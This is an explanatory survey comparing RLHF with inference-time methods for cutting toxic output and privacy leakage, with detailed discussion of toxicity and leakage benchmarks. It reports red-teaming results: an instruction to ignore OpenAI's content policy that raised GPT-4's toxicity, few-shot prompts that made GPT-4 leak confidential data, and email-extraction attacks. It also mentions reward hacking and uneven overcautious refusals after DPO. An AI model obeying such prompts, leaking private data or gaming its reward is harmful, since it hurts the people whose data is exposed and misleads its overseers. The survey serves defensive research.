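# Reducing toxic output and protecting private information in language models: inference-time control compared with RLHF

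## The two problems and the places to intervene

Large language models, which generate the text in chatbots and writing assistants, sometimes produce rude, hateful or threatening text and sometimes disclose personal information. Developers can address either problem by changing the model through training or by intervening while it generates a reply. The most common training method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of replies that people prefer. Intervening during generation is called inference-time control, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. Many systems combine the two, so the "base model" in a paper on inference-time control, meaning the model before the control is applied, may already have been through RLHF.

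### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until an end marker or a length limit stops the process. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

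Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model generates an insult or a phone number one token at a time, each with its own probability, and no step in this loop checks the reply as a whole.

The rule for picking each token is separate from the model. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such rules, describes the usual ones. Greedy search takes the most probable token. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a random draw, and top-p sampling limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. These rules control how varied the text is, but none of them takes its meaning into account.

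A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, often billions of them. They hold whatever the model retains from training and stay the same for every user and request. The internal states are the numbers the model computes from the weights and the current text, layer by layer, to produce the next-token probabilities. The content of the current conversation affects the output through these states. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer stores a "key" and a "value" for every token and uses them when processing later tokens.

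### Toxic text and private information

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) define toxicity as harmful, offensive or inappropriate content, usually at the level of words. In practice, researchers measure it with a classifier that scores each text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). Li and colleagues used Perspective API, a commercially deployed classifier. A claim that a method halves toxicity is therefore a claim about classifier scores. The classifier needs only the text, since an insult is usually recognisable from the reply alone.

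Privacy leaks are harder to identify than toxic output because the same email address can be a correct answer in one reply and a leak in another, depending on where it came from and who receives it.

Memorised private information is personal data in the training text that the model can reproduce. Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already public as contact information for a software project. The objection is that the model can repeat them in settings unrelated to it.

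In-context private information is personal data that the model receives in the current conversation or documents and should not pass on. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with invented meetings. In one, a participant tells the others in confidence that Kate is late because of a doctor's appointment and has serious health concerns, then reminds them that only 10K of funding is left. After Kate joins, the model must summarize the meeting for all attendees, including the funding but leaving out the health concerns.

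A remedy for one case may not help with the other. Developers can remove personal data from the training text, or train with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that neither measure helps in the meeting case, because Kate's condition was never in the training data. A rule that keeps medical remarks out of transcripts, in turn, doesn't remove the phone number from GPT-2's weights.

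Tests can easily blur the boundary between memorisation and in-context leakage. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) counts an email address as extracted if it occurs in the training data and some prompt makes the model output it. Taken literally, a prompt that contains the address and asks for it back would qualify. Carlini and colleagues noticed the same loophole in their own definition and avoided it by using only short prompts. Published "privacy" results also mix the two cases, although a good score on a test of one is no evidence about the other. Li and colleagues test in-context leakage by giving the model a piece of personal information, stressing that it is confidential and then asking for it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, test memorisation by showing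 the model five examples of people's email addresses and asking for someone else's.

In-context leakage can occur without any recognisable string appearing in the output. Assistants now store facts about their users, such as a pregnancy, and place them in the context of later requests. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) counts it as a leak if the output of a routine task reveals that such a memory was present, even if the output never states it. A filter that searches replies for phone numbers and addresses would miss this. The paper's standard comes from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whose data it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes.

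Privacy research has concentrated on memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4% were about leakage of training data and 2.0% were about leakage of context through AI agents. They consider word-for-word reproduction of pre-training data an overrated threat and see more danger in fine-tuning, where a model goes over a small dataset several times. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, likewise found that extraction increases with repetition in the training data, and also with model size. They treat inferring someone's age or location from clues in their writing as a separate problem, which requires no stored record.

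### Changing the weights: RLHF

The familiar form of RLHF comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers write good replies to prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this.
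2. Reward model. The model produces several replies to the same prompt and labellers rank them. The developers then train a second model to give the preferred reply a higher score. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning. The language model answers further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

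The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of people preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead gives it about 88%. The reward model can therefore learn only what the comparisons contain. Li and colleagues observe that the popular open datasets are general-purpose collections, not built specifically to address toxicity or privacy.

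The third step maximises the reward minus a penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective, averaged over prompts x and replies y, as

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference, the model as it stood after the first step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

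KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all replies y

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. For a choice between two tokens, moving the probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a divergence of 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Moving them from 99/1 to 50/50 gives 1.61, because half the probability is now on a token to which the reference model gave only 1%. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized, so the model stays close to the reference when β is large and can move further from it to increase the reward when β is small.

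The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov and colleagues. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also restate a known result about the best solution to this objective:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Perfect RLHF would reweight the replies that the reference model could already give. A low score makes a toxic reply rarer, but no finite score reduces its probability to zero. This matters to anyone who needs a guarantee about every reply, not just the average.

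Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty becomes implicit, because the loss compares the model's probabilities with those of the reference model throughout training.

### Leaving the weights alone

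The formula for π* treats the ideal result as a reweighting of an existing model's replies, so a developer can try to do the reweighting during generation instead of training the model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into methods that improve the generator and add-ons that work on a frozen one. Methods that improve the generator are efficient to run but hard to reconfigure, while add-ons keep the reward adjustable after training. The simplest add-on is an instruction in the prompt, although Wang and colleagues warn that small changes of wording can alter the results considerably. The remaining options differ in where they act.

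Filters and best-of-K both act on finished text. A filter scores the reply and blocks or replaces it if it fails, while best-of-K draws K replies, scores them all and keeps the highest. Neither changes how the model generates text, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that this limits sampling methods to candidates the base model can produce. If one reply in ten to a hostile prompt is acceptable, 16 independent draws will contain no acceptable reply about 19% of the time. Best-of-K also shifts the distribution of replies users receive away from the base model's, even though no weights change. Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound on this KL divergence of log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.64 for K = 4 and 1.84 for K = 16.

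Controlled decoding changes the next-token probabilities before each token is sampled. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate model, called a prefix scorer, to estimate from a partly written reply how well the finished reply will score. Tokens that lead towards low-scoring replies then become less likely. The idea is older than InstructGPT, since Ouyang and colleagues, who introduced that model, list word-blocking during generation and steering by a second, usually smaller, language model among existing approaches.

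Steering methods change a model's internal states, the numbers inside its layers, and this changes the token probabilities. *GrAInS* (2025) distinguishes steering from filtering, reranking and token penalties, which all operate at the output layer. The change is often a fixed vector that researchers have found to correspond to some quality of the text. Suffix steering, which Cai and colleagues introduced, computes a new change for each request. It asks the model a yes-or-no question about the draft, then uses the gradient of the answer to adjust the stored keys and values before the model writes again. A small trained add-on, the prefix controller, can then reproduce the effect without repeating the gradient-based search. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that modifying internal states may damage the model's knowledge of its tasks.

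Some systems fit more than one category. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, call their method test-time alignment, but its first stage edits the weights. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers, take the difference between the copy and the original as a "harm vector", and subtract the largest components of that vector from the original weights. They then steer the token probabilities. Anyone who needs the weights unchanged may want to check what a label like "test-time" includes.

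Access to the model often determines the choice between inference-time control and RLHF before any results are compared. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) recommends inference-time methods when the weights are frozen or inaccessible. This advice generally holds for frozen weights, but when the weights are inaccessible it holds only for methods that work on text and tokens. A customer using a provider's interface may get replies, and perhaps token probabilities, but normally cannot read or change the model's internal states.

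| Option | What it changes | Access it needs | Can it be switched off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (PPO or DPO) | The weights | Weights and the means to train them | Only by going back to the earlier weights |
| Filtering | Which finished replies reach the user | Reply text | Yes, per request |
| Best-of-K | Which of K replies reaches the user | Repeated sampling and a scorer | Yes, per request |
| Controlled decoding | Next-token probabilities | Those probabilities, and control over the choice of token | Yes, per request; its strength is adjustable |
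| Steering with a fixed vector | Internal states | Reading and writing internal states | Yes, per request |
| Suffix steering | Stored keys and values | Internal states and gradients | Yes, per request |
| Prefix controller | Internal states, through a trained add-on | Internal states; gradients once, to train the add-on | Yes, by removing the add-on |

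## Setting the requirements and measuring them

Before comparing methods, a developer has to turn "not toxic" and "does not leak" into numbers by choosing the prompts, deciding what counts as a failure, combining many results into one figure and setting a limit for it. These choices can affect a result as much as the method being tested, and published figures with the same name are often based on different choices.

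### Scoring toxicity

Most studies of toxic output take their prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale because toxic sentences are rare in an ordinary sample. They cut each sentence in half, and the model under test continues the first half, which is about 12 tokens long. About 22,000 of these prompts are toxic. The other 77,000 show how often a model produces toxic text when the prompt is not toxic.

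The scores come from Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make people leave a discussion. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score of 0.8 as an 80% probability that the text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw set the scale on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If only 3% of a model's replies are toxic, a reply that scores 0.8 has about an 11% probability of being toxic. A higher score also indicates more confidence that the text is toxic, not more severe toxicity. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, so an insult after that point doesn't affect the score.

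Four summary figures are common:

- Average toxicity is the mean score over all replies.
- Toxic fraction is the share of replies that count as toxic.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among several replies to the same prompt, usually 25, and averages these maxima over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of those replies is toxic.

Average toxicity and expected maximum toxicity can differ widely for the same model. Suppose 97% of replies score 0.05 and 3% score 0.90. Average toxicity is then 0.08, which looks harmless. But the probability of at least one toxic reply in 25 is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%, and expected maximum toxicity is 0.50. Gehman and colleagues found similar values for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts: an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. If all prompts were equally risky, a rate of 2.6%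 per reply would be enough to produce the 48%, so that figure doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's replies were toxic.

Any comparison has to use the same number of replies per prompt. If 3% of replies are toxic, a set of 5 contains a toxic one only 14% of the time. Li and colleagues drew 5 replies per prompt, so their expected maximum toxicity is not comparable with a figure based on 25. Gehman and colleagues' results have the same problem. They drew 25 replies for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, which steers GPT-2's internal states with a classifier's gradients, because PPLM took 14 seconds per reply, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had a toxicity probability of 17%, compared with 23% for further pre-training on non-toxic text. With 25 replies, PPLM's figure could have been as high as 37%, so these results don't show which method was better.

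Measured toxicity also depends on the instructions that accompany the prompt. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a test suite, tested the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available at the time on 1,200 non-toxic prompts. GPT-4's expected maximum toxicity was 0.11 with ordinary instructions and 0.91 with instructions to ignore OpenAI's content policy and prefer rude language. The relevant figure depends on whether users of the finished service can write such instructions.

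*GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, treats even one toxic suggestion in 100 as a serious problem for applications. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of replies are toxic, a tester needs about 300 independent replies, none of them toxic. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. The prompts should resemble those the service will receive. RealToxicityPrompts contains far more toxic text than ordinary traffic does, so rates measured on it don't apply to ordinary use.

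### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and will not offer direct migration support, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the tool, and nobody will be able to reproduce the scores in them after it closes.

The scores were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. They counted 11,676 toxic prompts, compared with 21,744 in the published dataset, although the texts were identical. When they rescored the published output of UDDIA, a detoxification method, its expected maximum toxicity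 dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new method could therefore beat an old published figure by that margin without being any better. Rescoring also led to 24 changes of rank on HELM, a public benchmark that covered 37 models at the time. The researchers advise anyone comparing methods to rescore all the texts together and publish the date.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the possible replacements:

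| Tool | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | An open classifier for 7 languages (Perspective covers 18) | It learned from Jigsaw's competition data, and it scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free scoring in 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open weights, with a definition that the tester writes into the prompt | Results depend on that prompt, and few people keep track of its versions |

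They judge that no available classifier has both a fixed version that others can cite and a clear definition of what it measures. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. They have also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. This archive preserves a baseline for comparison with older research, but it can't be used to score a new model's output.

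### When the classifier is wrong

Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and LGBTQIA+ content, while it misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. They also cite two studies that found differences between languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, and Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. Outsiders who measure these differences can't explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training data or how.

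These mistakes do more damage when the same classifier both steers the model and evaluates the result. A method that suppresses whatever Perspective flags would make African-American English rarer in the replies, and the resulting drop in Perspective scores would count as a fall in toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues describe such a loop in DExperts, a controlled-generation method that relied on Perspective scores for both its training labels and its evaluation. Best-of-K has a similar weakness, because the reply with the lowest score out of 16 may be the one whose toxicity the classifier most underestimated rather than the least toxic one.

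The classifier that scores a model's output should not also be used to steer the model. Cai and colleagues steer the model with its own yes-or-no answers and score the output with Perspective. People should also read a sample of replies, because classifiers trained on web comments can do worse on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 human-written documents but only 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. Testers can check the classifier for bias by running it on harmless text in several dialects and about several groups, then reporting the share it wrongly flags as toxic for each. Some disagreement will remain because users differ over what is toxic.

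### Testing for leaks

*DecodingTrust* tests memorised and in-context private information separately. The memorisation test uses about 3,300 names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the company's employee emails. Cai and colleagues used the version with five examples of other people's addresses. The tester checks whether the first address in the output is correct. GPT-4 got 48% right when the five examples had the same email domain as the target, and less than 1% when they had other domains.

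*BEAVER* (2025), a paper on software for verifying language models, still uses the test. It applies it to 50 targets and counts a leak whenever the reply contains any of 3,294 Enron email addresses. This rule catches leaks about people other than the target, but it could also count an address that the model merely copied from the examples in its prompt.

*DecodingTrust* tests whether a model protects in-context information it was told in confidence, and Li and colleagues adapted this test. It covers 18 kinds of data, such as phone numbers and passwords, with 100 runs each. In the basic version, the system prompt instructs the model to protect the information. Other versions add sample exchanges in which the assistant either refuses to disclose the information or discloses it. GPT-4 protected all 18 kinds in the basic version but leaked all of them after three examples of disclosure. Li and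 colleagues reused only a basic version without examples, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when users push the model towards disclosure.

A related test in *DecodingTrust* replaces the numbers and passwords with events such as a divorce, and its results depended heavily on wording and scoring. GPT-4 sometimes passed on news told "confidentially" but not news told "in confidence". The leakage rate was also much higher when the scorer counted as leaks replies that began with "Yes" and then added a warning about gossip.

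Testing each target only once underestimates what a persistent attacker could obtain. A stricter measure, verbatim recall within k attempts, counts a target as leaked if any of k outputs contains the exact address. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40%. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used k = 10. To avoid mistaking guesses for memorized addresses, they discarded every address that could be derived from the person's name by a common pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, and drew 200 targets from the rest. They also invented 100 people with addresses that do not occur in the corpus. A model can produce these decoy addresses only by guessing, so the decoy rate indicates how many apparent leaks could be lucky guesses.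 However, the decoys contain two-digit numbers and may be harder to guess than some of the real addresses, so a decoy rate of zero is convincing only because the researchers had already removed the patterned addresses.

Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked models to list any Enron addresses they knew, without naming a target. Precision, the share of listed addresses that are genuine, was 82% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Unlike recall, which measures how much of the private data gets out, precision measures how far an attacker can trust any one address in the output.

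### Memory or completion from cues

A model can produce a correct address without having memorised it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that this accounts for most of the leakage that earlier studies reported. They measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and target ÷ length of the target

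Luo and colleagues count a correct completion as evidence of memorization only when the overlap between the prompt and the correct answer is below a set threshold. For example, if the prompt contains a fax number that shares the first eight digits of a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.8.

They tested mGPT models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Because the training corpus is public, they could check which email addresses it contained. Given the 100 tokens that preceded an address in the training text, the largest model completed 1.08% of addresses correctly. Overlap averaged 0.90 for the successes and 0.50 for the failures, and the success rate was close to zero when overlap was below 0.5. When the prompt named the person instead of quoting the original text, about 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. The models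 could also complete addresses that were not in the training data if the prompt contained strong enough cues.

This weakens the usual reading of *DecodingTrust*'s 48%. Using the right domain in the examples raised GPT-4's success rate about a hundredfold, and many personal addresses are easy to guess once the domain is known. In a prompt printed in *BEAVER*, one example address is the person's listed name followed by the provider's domain.

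Zhang and Mireshghallah reply that their request for a list doesn't hint at any particular address, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 50 real ones. This is not conclusive, since a model that knows the names of Enron's staff and the company's address format could construct some of them. Their test with named targets is better evidence, because DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered 15.5% of the targets within ten attempts even without the patterned addresses.

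Both findings may be correct for the models tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 is about fifty times the size of the largest mGPT model, and larger models tend to leak more of their training data. Luo and colleagues also limit their claim to what outsiders can extract from pre-trained models, and do not cover fine-tuning or attacks with access to the weights.

Whether the model remembered a private address or worked it out affects the remedy more than the harm, because the user receives the address either way. Deleting the record from the training data helps only if the model remembered it, whereas a control on the output can block it in either case.

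### Measuring the side effects

A model that refused every request or produced nonsense would pass all of these tests, so a requirement must also limit how the control may change the rest of the model's behaviour.

Perplexity helps detect garbled text. It measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Cai and colleagues report it alongside toxicity. On Llama-3.1-8B, a decoding method called Model Arithmetic reduced the toxicity score from 0.394 to 0.244 but raised perplexity from 3.25 to 19.10. The toxicity score alone would not have shown this probable loss of quality. Perplexity does not detect refusals, however, because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a fluent and predictable sentence.

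Refusals need their own count on each of two sets of prompts: requests for private data, where a refusal is usually right, and harmless requests, where it is an unnecessary intervention. Zhang and Mireshghallah detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which takes little computation but misses unusual wordings. Without such a count, a low leakage figure is hard to interpret. In one *DecodingTrust* test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revealed fewer addresses than GPT-Neo, an open model with only 2.7 billion parameters, possibly because they often answered that the text contained too little information. The addresses could still have been in their weights. Cai and colleagues' privacy table likewise lists only the numbers of correct addresses and correct domains, so a zero could come from a refusal, a false address or broken text.

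Task accuracy shows whether the model can still do its job. Zhang and Mireshghallah checked it with 60 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At 80% accuracy, a sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed. Where possible, it is better to test the model on the job itself. In the meeting example, a tester can score whether the summary leaves out Kate's health and whether it still mentions the remaining funds.

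Measuring KL divergence from the base model requires no task, but it can't distinguish improvements from damage, since a polite answer and a string of nonsense may be equally far from what the base model would have written. It is most useful for comparing methods that reach the same toxicity or leakage, because the one with the lower divergence has changed less of the model's other behaviour.

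## Training a model to be less toxic with human feedback

Developers who use RLHF to reduce toxicity have to choose which pairs of replies to train on, whether the reward is general or specific to toxicity, whether to use PPO or DPO, how strong to make the KL penalty, and when to stop training. The pairs and the reward seem to matter most. In published experiments, training on general preference data left toxicity roughly unchanged, while training aimed at toxicity cut it by half or more.

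### Results with general preference data

Li and colleagues tested general preference data on four pre-trained models: Meta's Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), a family of open research models. The data came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which crowdworkers compared pairs of replies from a chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the chosen replies from about 100,000 pairs, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. They measured five qualities before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after PPO or DPO.

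| Quality | Average change after RLHF | Where the change arose |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Negligible | Slight rise in fine-tuning, slight fall in PPO or DPO |
| Machine ethics (recognising wrong actions) | 31% better | Both steps |
| Stereotypical bias (agreeing with prejudiced statements) | 150% higher | Mostly fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness (accuracy on questions that invite common errors) | 25% lower | Mostly fine-tuning |
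| Leakage of in-context private information | 12% higher | Mostly PPO or DPO |

The ethics and bias figures are relative changes. The share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The bias score, the share of prejudiced statements a model agrees with, rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8. A greater tendency to say yes could explain both results, because every action in the ethics test is wrong, so "yes, this is wrong" is always correct, and "yes, I agree" always counts as bias in the bias test. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the bias result may arise because the helpfulness data teaches models to agree with users.

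The small changes in toxicity were often within the margin of error. Results were similar for toxic and non-toxic prompts, with or without an instruction to be rude. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the training data, which they scored with Perspective API. Of the chosen replies, 5.7% scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then counteract this, because the rejected reply is usually more toxic.

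The same percentages show why the push against toxicity is weak. A pair discourages toxicity if only the rejected reply is toxic and encourages it if only the chosen reply is. Pairs that discourage toxicity outnumber those that encourage it by 8.6 − 5.7 = 2.9 per 100. In at least 85 of every 100 pairs, both replies fall on the same side of the 0.5 threshold, so the preference mostly reflects something other than toxicity. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the toxic chosen replies and retraining.

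Two details of the experiment could also hide a change in toxicity. Li and colleagues used a much lower learning rate for the two largest models than for the smallest (50 times lower in fine-tuning), so training may have changed them less. Training also made the replies more predictable. The perplexity of Llama-7B's own replies fell from 6.38 to 5.72 after PPO. When five replies to a prompt become more alike, the highest of their toxicity scores moves closer to the average, so expected maximum toxicity could stay level even if average toxicity rose slightly.

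Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, though they tested none above 7 billion parameters. Their results apply to general preference data and do not rule out using RLHF to reduce toxicity.

### What the preference pairs contain

The Helpful and Harmless dataset has two parts. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of two, without being given a definition of harm.

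Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were failures, such as nonsense or a repetition of the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful replies that crowdworkers chose only because the alternative was worse. The 43.7% is compatible with the 5.7% that Li and colleagues found, because "harmful" is broader than "toxic" and includes, for example, instructions for theft that contain no rude words.

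Neither PPO nor DPO can correct for comparisons in which both replies are bad, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two replies' scores. Training therefore treats a harmful reply preferred to a worse one the same as a good reply preferred to a bad one. When annotators prefer nonsense to an insult, the model learns to answer hostile prompts with nonsense, and its toxicity score improves.

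The preference pairs can also introduce bias. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the dataset, which also contains many slurs and mentions of crime. They trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on the dataset with DPO and found that this can make models more overcautious about some demographic groups than others. Testers can detect this by sending the same harmless request about different groups and counting the refusals for each.

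One remedy is to judge safety separately from helpfulness, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. *Optimus* (2025) reports that Meta trained a dedicated reward model for safety and also used safety context distillation. In this technique, the model first writes replies with a safety instruction in its prompt. Developers then fine-tune it on those replies without the instruction, so that it behaves as if the instruction were there.

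Another option is to weight some pairs more than others. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset, with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Standard DPO made all four models drift on a separate constraint score, and reweighting the pairs reduced the drift in each.

### Rewarding low toxicity directly

A developer can also replace the human preferences with a toxicity classifier and use its score as the reward. The training step is the same as in RLHF, but nobody has to compare replies. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, did this with GPT-2 large and Perspective API, giving a reward of 1 for a non-toxic reply and 0 for a toxic one, with values in between. They compared PPO, which OpenAI had just used for InstructGPT, with their own method, Quark, which repeats three steps:

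1. The model generates replies to the training prompts, and the classifier scores them.
2. The program sorts all replies so far into five groups of equal size by score and assigns each group its own marker.
3. The model trains on the replies in each group with the group's marker in front, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original.

When the finished model is in use, the program always supplies the marker of the best group. Lu and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 replies to each:

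| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| After PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| After Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

If all prompts were equally risky, PPO's result would mean the share of toxic replies fell from about 2.9% to 0.2%. The improvement carried over to creative-writing prompts from another dataset, where toxicity probability fell from 61.0% to 4.8% with PPO and to 1.8% with Quark.

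Perspective API provided both the reward and the final scores, so these results could partly reflect text that exploits the classifier's mistakes. Human judges found a smaller difference. On the original type of prompt, they rated Quark's text as less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They were evenly split between Quark and PPO on those prompts, at 12% each, but favoured Quark by 15% to 8% on the creative-writing prompts. Training reduced toxicity as people perceive it, but Quark's advantage over PPO is less certain.

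Researchers can also check the result with fewer resources by scoring the replies with classifiers that were not used in training. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) did this for GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, after PPO with a hate-speech classifier as the reward. The researchers scored the finished models with that classifier and three others, and the main finding held under all four. Two versions of PPO that selected training samples by their estimated effect on the expected reward reached roughly a tenth of the toxicity of standard PPO. Selecting samples by their effect on the training loss left toxicity close to the standard result.

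Selecting samples can also save computation. *RL-IF* (2026) used the same base model with a toxicity classifier as the reward. On average, its selection method reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as the standard procedure.

### PPO or DPO

A developer who already has a good toxicity classifier can use it directly to score new replies during PPO training. DPO instead needs pairs of replies that differ in toxicity, which are harder to find.

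Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, automatically generated pairs of preferred and rejected text. They prompted GPT-2 medium with sentences from Wikipedia and used its normal continuations as the preferred text. For the rejected text, they made the model more toxic with PPLM, the steering method that Gehman and colleagues had tested for detoxification. Training GPT-2 medium on the resulting 24,576 pairs with DPO reduced its average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, while its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

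Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training with newer models and scored the replies with Detoxify. The last column is calculated from the log perplexities they report:

| Base model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | about 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | about 110% |
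| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | about 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | about 30% |

Li and colleagues also used DPO on pre-trained models and tested them on about 1,200 prompts of the same kind, but found almost no change in toxicity. The most obvious difference is the training pairs, though the training settings and the toxicity measure also differed. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, PPO and DPO gave similar results for toxicity, so the data probably matter more than the algorithm.

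PPO and DPO can fail in different ways. PPO depends on an accurate reward model, and the one Li and colleagues used agreed with the human choice in only 69% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, its reward keeps rising, but its ratings from an independent classifier and human readers don't improve.

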